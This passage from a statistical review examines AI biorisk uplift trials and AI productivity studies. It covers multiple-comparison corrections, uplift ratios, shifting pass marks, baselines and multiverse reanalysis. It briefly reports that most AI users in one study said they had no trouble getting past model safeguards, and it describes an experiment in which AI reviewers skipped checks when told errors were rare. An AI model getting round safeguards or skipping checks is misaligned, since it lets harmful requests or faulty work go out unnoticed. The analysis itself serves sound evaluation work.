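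OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons when it judged these gains. Under the common Bonferroni correction, a study with ten tests needs a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, to call a result significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such a correction was too strict here and hid a worrying result. His objection has some merit, because the correction is conservative when outcomes are closely related, as accuracy and completeness are. With 25 people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations at the 0.05 threshold, but the effect must be about 1.0 standard deviations for the same chance at 0.005.

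Dropping the correction would have let OpenAI's critics pick the most alarming of several outcomes. A joint test of the kind used for specification curves would suit the data better, since it accounts for the overlap between outcomes, but it would still test only whether GPT-4 had any effect. A gain of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale doesn't show whether anyone's answer had become good enough to be dangerous.

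RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, compared attack plans written by 12 teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. Experts rated each plan's viability on a nine-point scale. Ratings were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone, but neither difference was significant. With four teams per condition, a two-sided rank test can reach significance only if every team in one condition outscores every team in the other.

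The two studies also tested different versions of AI access. RAND's teams used models with their public safeguards in place and had trouble with refusals, while OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. RAND's result is therefore about models as the public could use them, and OpenAI's is closer to what the underlying model could do. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards too, but 89.6% of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. (That counts people who didn't mention a problem, which is weaker evidence than a record of which requests succeeded.)

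### Ratios, differences and lost marks

Anthropic has run a series of uplift trials for its Claude models. In a 2025 post, Anthropic said it uses the internet as the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no human uplift trials for six other AI companies, including OpenAI, so it evidently leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

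*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the model, reports average scores of 63% with AI and 25% without in the trial for Claude Opus 4. In a different trial, for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates were asked to write a laboratory protocol. Anthropic reports an average score of 66.8% with AI, 1.97 times the control group's, which implies a control score of about 33.9%.

The table restates these results and those of Zhang and colleagues in three ways. The last column shows how much AI reduced the share of marks that people lost.

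| Study | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points | Cut in lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, acquisition plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 | 51% |
| Opus 4.5, written protocol | 34% | 67% | 2.0 | 33 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, pathogen test | 10% | 41% | 4.0 | 31 | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues, overall | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues' overall result looks larger than either of Anthropic's when measured as a ratio, but it is the smallest of the four when measured by difference or lost marks. The same gain in points produces a larger ratio when the control group does badly, which is also why the Active Site trial could rule out a gain of 10 points but not a doubling.

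Ratios also need a meaningful zero. On a scale from 1 to 9, a rise from 2 to 3 is a 50% increase, but if the same scale were numbered from 0 to 8, the rise would be from 1 to 2, which is a doubling. Ratings like RAND's therefore shouldn't be turned into ratios. A percentage of rubric marks has a zero, but the marks aren't units of danger, because ten marks for background knowledge may matter less than one mark for a step that everything else depends on.

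Even the raw scores can be hard to establish. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic shows the average scores from its protocol trial only in a chart, and published readings of the chart differ. One gives 0.64 for biologists with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, which would mean a ratio of 1.73, a gain of 27 points and a 43% cut in lost marks. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, gives a control score of 0.27, which would raise the ratio to 2.4, the gain to 37 points and the cut to 51%. The two readings may refer to different groups, because Anthropic included an earlier trial with its own control group for comparison, and neither reading is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

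### From an estimate to a yes or no

A developer's risk threshold turns a continuous estimate into a yes-or-no finding, and a small change in the estimate can then change the answer.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 found an uplift ratio of 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a control group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

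*Claude 4* gives each group's score as plus or minus 13 points, without specifying whether that is a standard error or a 95% margin. Under either reading, the trial couldn't reliably distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. If the true ratio were 3.5, the estimate from a trial this noisy would still fall below the threshold roughly 22% of the time if the 13 points are a 95% margin, and roughly 34% of the time if they are a standard error. A developer that compared only the point estimate with the threshold would often be falsely reassured.

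Ho and Berg report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic activated stronger protections as a precaution, rather than treating 2.53 as a pass, because it could not clearly rule out the risk. An analyst who required the upper end of the interval to fall below the threshold would reach the same conclusion.

For the Opus 4.5 protocol trial, Anthropic preregistered two signals of concern. One was a ratio above 2. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the AI group's protocols, out of a possible 18. (A critical failure is an error that would probably ruin the whole procedure.) The results were 1.97 and 5.8, so the model triggered neither signal. The choice of measure and baseline could have changed that:

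- If one of the 11 people in the control group had scored about 6 percentage points lower, the ratio would have reached 2.
- A threshold of 30 points on the difference would have given a "yes", because the gain was about 33 points.
- The control group in the earlier Opus 4 trial averaged about 27%. Against that baseline, the ratio would have been 2.4.

The last comparison would have been unfair because participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days instead of four. Anthropic rightly used each trial's own control group. But the example shows that whether a model crosses a ratio threshold depends as much on the control group's conditions as on the model. Giving everyone two more days may raise the control group's score and lower the ratio, even if the AI group's protocols improve.

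Rescoring can also change the ratio. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 group's average as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.8, a drop several times larger than the gap between 1.97 and the threshold.

### Moving the pass mark

Anthropic also tightened the failure criterion in the Opus 4.6 card, from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures. After further analysis and consulting experts, it concluded that the new figure better represented the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, more than either limit. Two months later, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old criterion but not the new one.

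There is a good argument for the lower number, an average of 1.8 failures per protocol. If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently, only about 0.6% of protocols would have no failures at an average of 4.5, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. Failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the true shares could be higher. Still, the old criterion could trigger a warning when hardly anyone had a workable protocol.

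The argument against making the pass mark harder to reach is that it could delay a warning meant to come early. If thousands of people tried, even 0.6% could matter. A company that sets its own pass mark and later raises it should expect questions, even when its reasons are sound. Reporting the result against both the old and new marks would answer most of those questions with no downside.

No protocol in the Mythos Preview trial met the stricter standard of completeness. Among the 12 biologists who used the model, the best protocol had two critical failures. A study can therefore find a large gain in average score even when nobody produced a viable plan. The Opus 4.6 card reports a similar result. Twenty biologists with doctorates wrote proposals for new biological methods, and those with AI scored about twice as high as the control group. Anthropic had required both a significant difference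 and some fully successful proposals, but the graders didn't broadly judge any proposal likely to succeed.

These results show that the average and the pass rate are separate estimands, not that the gains are unimportant. The average is more sensitive to gradual progress, but the pass rate is closer to the harm people worry about. With groups of about ten, though, a pass rate of zero is weak reassurance. If 20% of all similar people could succeed with AI, a group of 12 would contain no successes about 7% of the time.

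A threshold's wording leaves further room for judgment. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns "significant help" to expert-backed teams trying to create new kinds of weapon. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such help by making people more productive. It interprets the threshold as requiring a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and on that interpretation Mythos Preview falls short.

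### Older models and experts as baselines

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is convenient because the older model has already passed a safety review. In the Claude Opus 5 system card (2026), for example, Anthropic judges that the model poses no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and applies the same protections it used for another earlier model.

Small increases can add up unnoticed when each model is compared only with the one before it. If each of five successive models raised scores by 10% over the previous one, no single increase would look alarming, but the fifth model would score 61% above the starting point. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic states that it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but a control group that searches the internet in 2026 isn't a 2023 baseline, because the internet has changed.

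Comparisons across trials can also mislead because participants aren't randomly assigned to one trial or another. Users of Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on the protocol task, while users of the older Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. The newer model wasn't necessarily less helpful, since its users had three days instead of four and the groups contained different people.

Anthropic used specialists as the comparison group in a more recent exercise, described in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026). Six teams, all with access to Mythos 5, each designed a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three with a specialist. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had nullified the specialists' advantage.

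That may be true, but the exercise can't establish it. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have been ahead without it. If the ranking were pure chance, generalists would still take the top two places 20% of the time. Graders also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams did it in 16 hours, which is about 36 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. But the graders were guessing about a condition nobody tested. The developers in METR's study made the same kind of guess and got the direction of the effect wrong.

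*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross the higher threshold. It objects that the finding depends on subjective ratings by a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also estimates that the human baseline in an automated biology test had 2 to 10 times the resources of the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the expert baseline had less time than the novices. Both baselines should be reported with the time and money available to them, because an "expert level" reached in 15 minutes differs from one reached in three hours.

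### Should small studies test anything?

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for hypothesis tests at all. They ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT o1. Everyone attempted a common, harmless procedure over three days and could try again after a failure. The p-values below were calculated for this report using one-sided Fisher's exact tests.

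| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +40 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +20 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +20 | 0.50 |

With five people per arm, a two-sided test can reach the 5% level only if one arm has at least four more successes than the other. A significance test would almost certainly have shown no significant difference, so Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that it would have been of little use.

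They argue more broadly that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a single test to be informative. They would rather record the errors people make at each step and watch how they use the AI. Their early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak support this approach, since the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Developers can learn from that error without a control group, because the claim is only that the error happens.

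A claim that AI helps depends on what would have happened without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that their results are consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with AI having no effect or making performance somewhat worse. An approximate 95% interval for the first-attempt difference runs from −16 to +73 points. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants, not to stop measuring uncertainty. A small study can omit the p-value and still report the counts and the interval, which would keep readers from treating it as either a positive result or a reassuring one.

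Simply describing the results can also mislead. On the second day of the first attempt, one of four people in the control arm and three of five in the AI arm succeeded. This comparison leaves out the person who failed on day one, so it no longer compares the groups that the researchers randomized. To solve this problem, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend having everyone attempt every segment, even after failing the one before.

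They also propose a rule for the size of the AI group. If a determined attacker would give up after only 1% of failures, the study should include at least 100 people to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people are too few for that purpose, because if each has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none of them succeeds. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

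Romero-Severson and colleagues defend descriptive analysis partly by arguing that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go-or-no-go answer from uplift studies. But Anthropic needs one to apply its thresholds. A ten-person pilot can help a developer decide what to measure and which errors to look for, but it can't show that a model is below a threshold.

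## Testing conclusions across the AI productivity literature

Few dangerous-capability trials exist, but researchers have published dozens of studies on AI and productivity. The specifications in a multiverse share the same data and estimand, so differences between their results come from the analysis. Productivity studies also differ in their tasks, workers, tools and dates, so treating each study as a specification and counting how many favor AI would mix these differences with differences in analysis.

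In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task in 56% less time. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools. Reanalyzing either data set can show how robust its estimate is, but not whether the difference between the two results comes from the task, the developers' experience or the AI model, because all three differed between the studies.

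### What pooling can separate

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into an average. The usual random-effects version assumes that study *i* reports

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where μ is the average true effect, *u*ᵢ is how far the true effect in that study's setting lies from the average, and *e*ᵢ is sampling error. Each study's standard error indicates the likely size of *e*ᵢ, so the analyst can estimate how much of the spread in results reflects real differences. A statistic called *I*² gives that share as a percentage.

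The model does not explain the real differences between studies. Analysts can look for explanations by comparing groups of studies, such as those of students and those of professionals. But the studies were not randomly assigned to these groups, and in a set of 15 or 20, studies that differ in one characteristic often differ in several others.

### Coding assistants up to 2025

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful pooling of programming studies. It included studies that compared people programming with and without generative AI, measured productivity or learning objectively, and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The researchers found 17 qualifying studies among 10,115 records from four databases, and six more by following citations. Fourteen of the 23 studies measured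 productivity and gave 16 estimates.

Maier and colleagues converted each estimate to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the arms in standard deviations. The pooled productivity effect was 0.33, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58, so AI helped on average. But the true effects varied widely, with an *I*² of 99% and an estimated variance of 0.22. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect in a new setting anywhere from about −0.7 to +1.4. If true effects follow a normal distribution, AI would lower productivity in about a quarter of settings.

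The setting accounted for roughly 36% of the differences between studies. But the studies' published characteristics show how much else changes with the setting:

| Setting | Estimates | Pooled effect | What the studies measured | Lower risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | Time in all 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Company | 4 | 0.19 | Time in 1, commits in 2, lines of code in 1 | 2 of 4 |
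| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | Time in 1, commits in 4 | 4 of 5 |

(A *commit* is a saved set of changes to a project's code.) Only the laboratory effect is statistically significant. Maier and colleagues plausibly suggest that the simpler tasks in laboratories inflate the gains, but the laboratory studies also all measured time and all had a high risk of bias. Only two time estimates come from outside a laboratory, so it is hard to separate the effect of the setting from that of the outcome measured.

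Standardizing the results may also exaggerate the contrast. Suppose AI raises output by 20% in two settings. In a laboratory where everyone does the same task, the standard deviation of output might be 30% of the mean, which would make *g* 0.67. Across open-source projects of very different sizes, it might be 200% of the mean, and the same gain would give a *g* of 0.10. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion for some observational studies understates the effect for a similar reason.

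When a study reported several objective measures of productivity, they kept only one, giving priority to commits. They avoided lines of code where possible because AI can pad a program with comments. The choice is defensible, and keeping one measure stops a study with many outcomes from being counted several times. But developers can also raise their commit count by committing their work in smaller pieces. The published robustness checks don't include a version that uses a different measure from each study.

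The checks do cover the choice of studies. Leaving out one study at a time gave pooled effects between 0.24 and 0.38, all significant. Two small laboratory studies had the most influence, and removing either lowered the pooled effect noticeably. Maier and colleagues don't report the effect with both removed. If the two reductions added up, it could fall to about 0.15. Grouping estimates from the same study made little difference, giving 0.38.

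The evidence on publication bias is harder to interpret. Egger's test showed a strong tendency for less precise studies to report larger effects (p < 0.001). Journals may have rejected small studies with disappointing results, or small laboratory studies may have larger effects because their tasks suit AI. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies with unfavorable results are missing, found none. That is only mildly reassuring, because the method can miss publication bias when studies differ this much. The studies that Maier and colleagues rated at lower risk of bias had a pooled effect of just 0.08, with an interval of −0.29 to 0.45.

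Most of these studies used tools such as early versions of Copilot. The pooled estimate stayed stable as studies from 2022 to 2025 entered the analysis, but that is weak evidence about the coding agents of 2026.

### Learning is a separate question

Maier and colleagues analyzed learning separately, using 11 estimates from ten studies with 1,069 students. The pooled effect of AI on exam scores was 0.14, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.47. Students who could use AI during the exam scored much higher than the comparison group (0.76), while those who had used it only during the course scored about the same (−0.06).

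The first comparison measures performance with AI, and the second measures what students can later do without it. These are different estimands, and neither belongs in a productivity multiverse, because a tool can speed up work without teaching the user anything.

### Different weights for the same estimates

Reanalyzing a fixed set of published estimates is closer to a true multiverse, because only the method changes. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 1,161 estimates from 41 studies of many kinds of work and expressed them as percentage changes. They then averaged the estimates in five ways:

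| Assumption about the estimates | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | 26.2% |
| One true effect, so precise estimates dominate | 1.5% |
| True effects vary | 18.9% |
| True effects vary, and estimates from the same study are related | 20.4% |
| As above, and their sampling errors are also related | 16.7% |

The 1.5% figure weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error, so an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 points counts 10,000 times as much as one with a standard error of 10 points. That would make sense if AI had the same effect everywhere, but *I*² was 99.9%, meaning that sampling error explains almost none of the variation among estimates. Coupé and Wu reasonably prefer the last row, which fits the data best. Across the three methods that allow true effects to vary, the result ranges only from 17% to 20%.

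Correcting for publication bias matters more. One common correction fits a straight line between the estimates and their standard errors, then uses it to estimate the effect in a hypothetical study with no sampling error. This lowers the gain from 16.7% to 7.4%. A second version uses the squared standard error and leaves the gain at 16.7%. By convention, analysts use the second version if the effect from the first is still statistically different from zero. It was, so Coupé and Wu report about 17%. If the 7.4% estimate had been slightly less precise, the same convention could have led them to report a gain less than half as large.

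Both figures are well below the gains reported in the studies' abstracts, which averaged about 33% across the 20 that gave a percentage.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments on human-AI collaboration and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). Both signs held after outliers were removed, with effects of 0.45 and −0.20. The first comparison estimates uplift, while the second can help a manager decide whether to give the whole task to a person or to an AI.

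Vaccaro and colleagues excluded preprints, while Maier and colleagues included them. Eight of the 14 productivity studies that Maier and colleagues used, including METR's, had not passed peer review. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different evidence.

### Counting positive results

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, considered coding studies too varied for a statistical meta-analysis. They reviewed 45 papers and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes. The typical paper used about five. For task completion time alone, papers used seconds, percentage changes, agreement ratings and interview answers.

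In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, 63% of 167 results were positive, 10% were negative, 23% were neutral and the rest were mixed. The share depended on the type of evidence:

- 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.
- 82% of the tendencies that researchers simply described were positive, compared with 54% of results with a statistical test.

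Some of the difference may come from the survey questions. Developers who disagree with "AI improves my productivity" may mean that AI makes no difference or that it slows them down, so their answers cannot clearly show harm.

A count of positive results also leaves out effect sizes, and one paper can contribute many results. The 63%, like a share of specifications, isn't the probability that the claim is true.

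Wittig and colleagues also looked for *confounders*, by which they mean any circumstances that could change or distort the measured effect. They found 44, but only 15 of the 27 papers discussed any. Developer experience was the most common, discussed in six papers, while 38 of the 44 appeared in only one paper each. METR's 2025 paper alone accounted for 21. Reviewers can't adjust all the studies for the same circumstances because most studies never reported them.

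### Four kinds of outcome

*Time on fixed tasks* is the easiest outcome to interpret, because everyone does the same work. According to Lijo's summary, the interval for Peng and colleagues' 56% time saving runs from 21% to 89%, or a speedup of 1.3 to 9 times. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. Task success was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but that difference wasn't significant.

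Fixed tasks also tend to be simple. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Typical gains were 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. A large gain on a simple task may hold under every reasonable reanalysis and still poorly predict the gain in a job where deciding what to build takes most of the time.

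*Output counts* come from ordinary work, so they avoid this problem. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with Copilot at three companies. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, report that access to the assistant increased the number of completed tasks, especially among less experienced developers. But the effect of access can differ from the effect of use, because some developers who are offered the tool don't adopt it. At one company, only 44% of them adopted it in the first 29 weeks. If access had raised average output there by 10% and had no effect on non-adopters, the gain among adopters would have been about 23%.

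Counts can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces or pass more of it to reviewers. Wittig and colleagues found three results on how long code waits for review or approval. One showed a significant increase, one a significant decrease and one no significant change.

Speed and quality can improve together, or one can improve while the other declines. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 took 25% less time on tasks that suited the model, and their work scored at least 30% higher. In a trial with physicians, those with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. Measured by time alone, the physicians' result would have counted as a failure.

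Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover work that no experiment could time. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in 2 hours that would have taken 20, a tenfold speedup. But if the dashboard has little value and the researcher would never have built it without AI, the gain in value is small.

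Even the value estimates depended on the wording. METR asked how long respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer "half" to the second question, but the answers often didn't match. The median estimate of a 3-times gain may also depend on how strictly METR filters out inconsistent responses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR checked seven respondents who claimed gains of at least 10 times on two value questions. It could see public results for only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

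Surveys of representative samples give much smaller numbers. According to Merola and colleagues, AI users reported saving 3.8% of their working time in South Korea, 5.4% in the United States and about 3% in Denmark. These figures may be consistent with METR's. A saving of 5.4% is about 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week, which someone would save by tripling their speed on tasks that used to take a little over three hours a week. The surveys also covered different workers and, in some cases, older tools.

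Saving time doesn't guarantee more output. In the Korean survey, reported time savings correlated only weakly with reported changes in output, and workers spent some of the time they saved on leisure at work.

### Minutes saved and wrong answers

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo combines the time and accuracy results into a break-even cost:

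| | Correct answers | Average time | Minutes saved | Extra wrong answers | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | | | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.8 | 13.9 points | 49 min |
| GPT-4 with prompting advice | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 11.5 | 24.5 points | 47 min |

The break-even time for correcting an error is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the chance of an error. On 100 such tasks, consultants who had GPT-4 and the advice would save 1,150 minutes and give 24.5 more wrong answers. AI therefore saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than 1,150/24.5, or about 47 minutes, to correct. A client who acts on a wrong answer could easily lose more than that.

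The prompting advice made consultants faster and more often wrong, but it hardly changed the break-even cost. The conclusion depends much more on the cost of an error, which the experiment didn't measure. The conclusion applies only to tasks the model handles badly.

If a firm's consultants can't tell which tasks suit the model, the firm needs to know what share of tasks don't. Suppose a wrong answer loses five hours. Using AI with the prompting advice then loses about 62 minutes per unsuitable task, after counting the time saved. If suitable tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 25% of that time, the gain on each is about 9.5 minutes. AI would lose more time than it saved if unsuitable tasks made up more than about 13% of the work. This estimate leaves out the higher quality on suitable tasks, which would raise the threshold.

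Some time savings come from checking less. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that looked for wrong figures in company briefs, 30% of which were faulty. Reviewers told that the share was only 3% made about seven fewer checks, out of a possible nine, than reviewers who knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No faulty briefs went out when the reviewers knew the true rate. The experiment illustrates how a study that measures only time can count skipped checks as a productivity gain, though it doesn't show how people behave.

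### A better model and the same work

Observational studies leave more room for analysis choices because nobody controls who uses which tool. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the temporary loss of a model to reduce this problem. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Because the baseline is an older model rather than no AI, the study doesn't estimate the uplift from having AI.

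Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, where developers propose code changes as *pull requests*. Merging a pull request adds it to the project. Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days, compared the users' share with and without access to Fable 5, and subtracted the change over the same days among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

The study also includes a simpler comparison of pull requests made with each model on seven Wednesdays in July and August. In this table, positive numbers favor Fable 5:

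| Analysis | Difference in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| **Seven Wednesdays** | |
| All pull requests pooled | −2.6 (−4.6 to −0.5) |
| Adjusted for the date | −2.3 (−4.2 to −0.3) |
| Within the same developer | −2.1 (−4.9 to +0.6) |
| Within the same developer and project | −0.9 (−3.5 to +1.7) |
| **Suspension, pull requests that name a Claude model** | |
| Each pull request counts equally | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) |
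| At most 20 pull requests per developer | +3.6 (−1.1 to +8.3) |
| Each developer counts equally | +3.7 (−5.5 to +12.9) |
| **Suspension, all pull requests by these developers** | |
| Each pull request counts equally | +0.5 (−2.3 to +3.3) |
| Each developer counts equally | +3.6 (+0.1 to +7.1) |

A pooled ranking would put Fable 5 significantly behind the older Opus 4.8. The gap shrinks with *fixed effects*, which give each developer, or each developer's work on one project, a separate baseline. Some developers merge nearly everything they write, whichever model they use. If those developers prefer Opus 4.8, their habits improve its result in the pooled comparison.

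Weighting pull requests equally estimates the effect on the average pull request, so prolific developers dominate the result, whereas weighting developers equally estimates the effect for a typical developer. The developer-weighted estimate is 2 to 3 points higher, and in one version it is barely significant. A critic could pick that version to argue that Fable 5 helped, but Hua reports it with all the others, and the suspension estimates for seven-day merging are all below 4 points.

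Hua also studied developers who moved to newer models during five other upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Comparing work only within the same developer and project gave −1.2 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. Measuring the change against developers who didn't switch, and weighting each developer equally, gave 0.0. None of the three estimates suggests that better models raised the merge rate.

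The paper's title claims more than the merge rate can support. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who switched already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of pull requests, the developer who wrote the code also merged it 95% of the time, so a merge shows mainly that the developer considered the work finished. A better model could save hours on the same pull request without changing the merge rate. The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling. It rose 2.4% after upgrades, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%, so a gain of up to 10% remains possible.

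### Which claims survive which changes

| Claim | Changes it survives | Changes that weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants raised productivity on average in studies up to 2025 | Dropping any one study; grouping estimates by study | Keeping only open-source or company studies, or only those at lower risk of bias |
| Generative AI raises productivity by about 17% across many kinds of work | Different weights, if true effects can vary | Assuming one true effect (1.5%); a straight-line correction for publication bias (7.4%) |
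| People with AI outperform people alone | Removing outliers | Comparing them with the better of the person or the AI alone |
| Technical workers believe AI makes them more productive | Asking about speed or value | The size of the gain falls from 3 times to between 1.4 and 2 times when the question is about value |
| Consultants with GPT-4 were faster but more often wrong on a task that suited it badly | Adding or removing prompting advice | Moving to tasks that suit the model |
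| Access to Fable 5 changed the merge rate by only a few points | Different weights, fixed effects and samples in the suspension analysis | Wide intervals when developers count equally; no test of time saved |

Nobody appears to have published a census that applies the same multiverse procedure to each uplift claim, so the share of claims that survive is unknown. The nearest equivalent is *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used AI agents to reanalyze 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. A single analysis choice decided the result for 50 of 306 claims about the direction of an effect, or about 16%. That rate doesn't carry over to AI productivity studies, many of which are randomized trials with small samples. A similar census of these studies would first need the data from each one, and Maier and colleagues had trouble getting even summary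 statistics. When otherwise eligible studies left out necessary numbers, they wrote to the researchers, and none supplied them.

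## Independent reanalysis by human teams and AI agents

The people who run an uplift study usually choose its robustness checks too. They know the data best, but they also know which checks could weaken the main result, and they may not think to vary choices that everyone in their field makes the same way. An AI developer testing its own model also has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can run analyses that the original team didn't think of or didn't want to publish.

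In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao had AI agents reanalyze 324 papers. For each paper, an agent picked the four to six analysis choices that most threatened the main claim, then searched the text for any discussion of them. It found none for 42% of these 1,855 choices and a reason or check for only 7%. For another 18%, the paper contained a testable statement that the agent's rerun didn't support. These figures don't prove concealment, because the agent picked the choices after seeing which ones mattered. A second AI coder was also more lenient, finding no discussion of 34% of a sample of 116 choices, compared with the first coder's 42%.

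Authors' checks also tend to stay close to the published analysis. For 114 claims whose main estimate the agents had reproduced, Gao and Xiao counted how often the result kept both its sign and a p-value below 0.10. The published specification met both conditions 81% of the time, sometimes failing because the agents had replaced the authors' standard errors with ones they considered more suitable. Specifications that changed one choice met them 64% of the time, compared with 57% for two changes and 47% for three or more. A conventional robustness table, which changes one choice at a time, would therefore have made these claims look more robust than they were.

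### A planned grid or many analysts

An independent team can provide an outside view by listing the defensible choices and running every combination. Another approach is to give many analysts the same data and question and ask each for the analysis they think best. In a well-known 2018 example of the second approach, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine didn't.

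A planned grid makes it easy to see how each choice affects the result, because the specifications differ in known ways. Independent analysts usually differ in several choices at once and cover few of the combinations. If 16 people each ran one analysis of METR's developer trial, they could cover at most 16 of the 72 specifications in a modest grid, and several would probably make the same choices.

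A multiverse grid contains only the options its designer thought of. Independent analysts can find options the designer missed, and they can reveal that a question is ambiguous by interpreting it differently. An option's popularity among analysts may reflect their training or habits more than its validity. It therefore makes sense to have independent analysts propose options, then have a separate team screen them and combine them in a grid.

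The main obstacle to using many analysts has been the labor required. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also by Gao and Xiao, describes a project in which 164 finance teams with 343 researchers spent about 27 person-years on a single dataset.

### Reanalyzing 100 studies

The broadest test by human analysts is *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), which covers a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five people independently reanalyzed the original data for one claim from each study. Other researchers then judged whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate.

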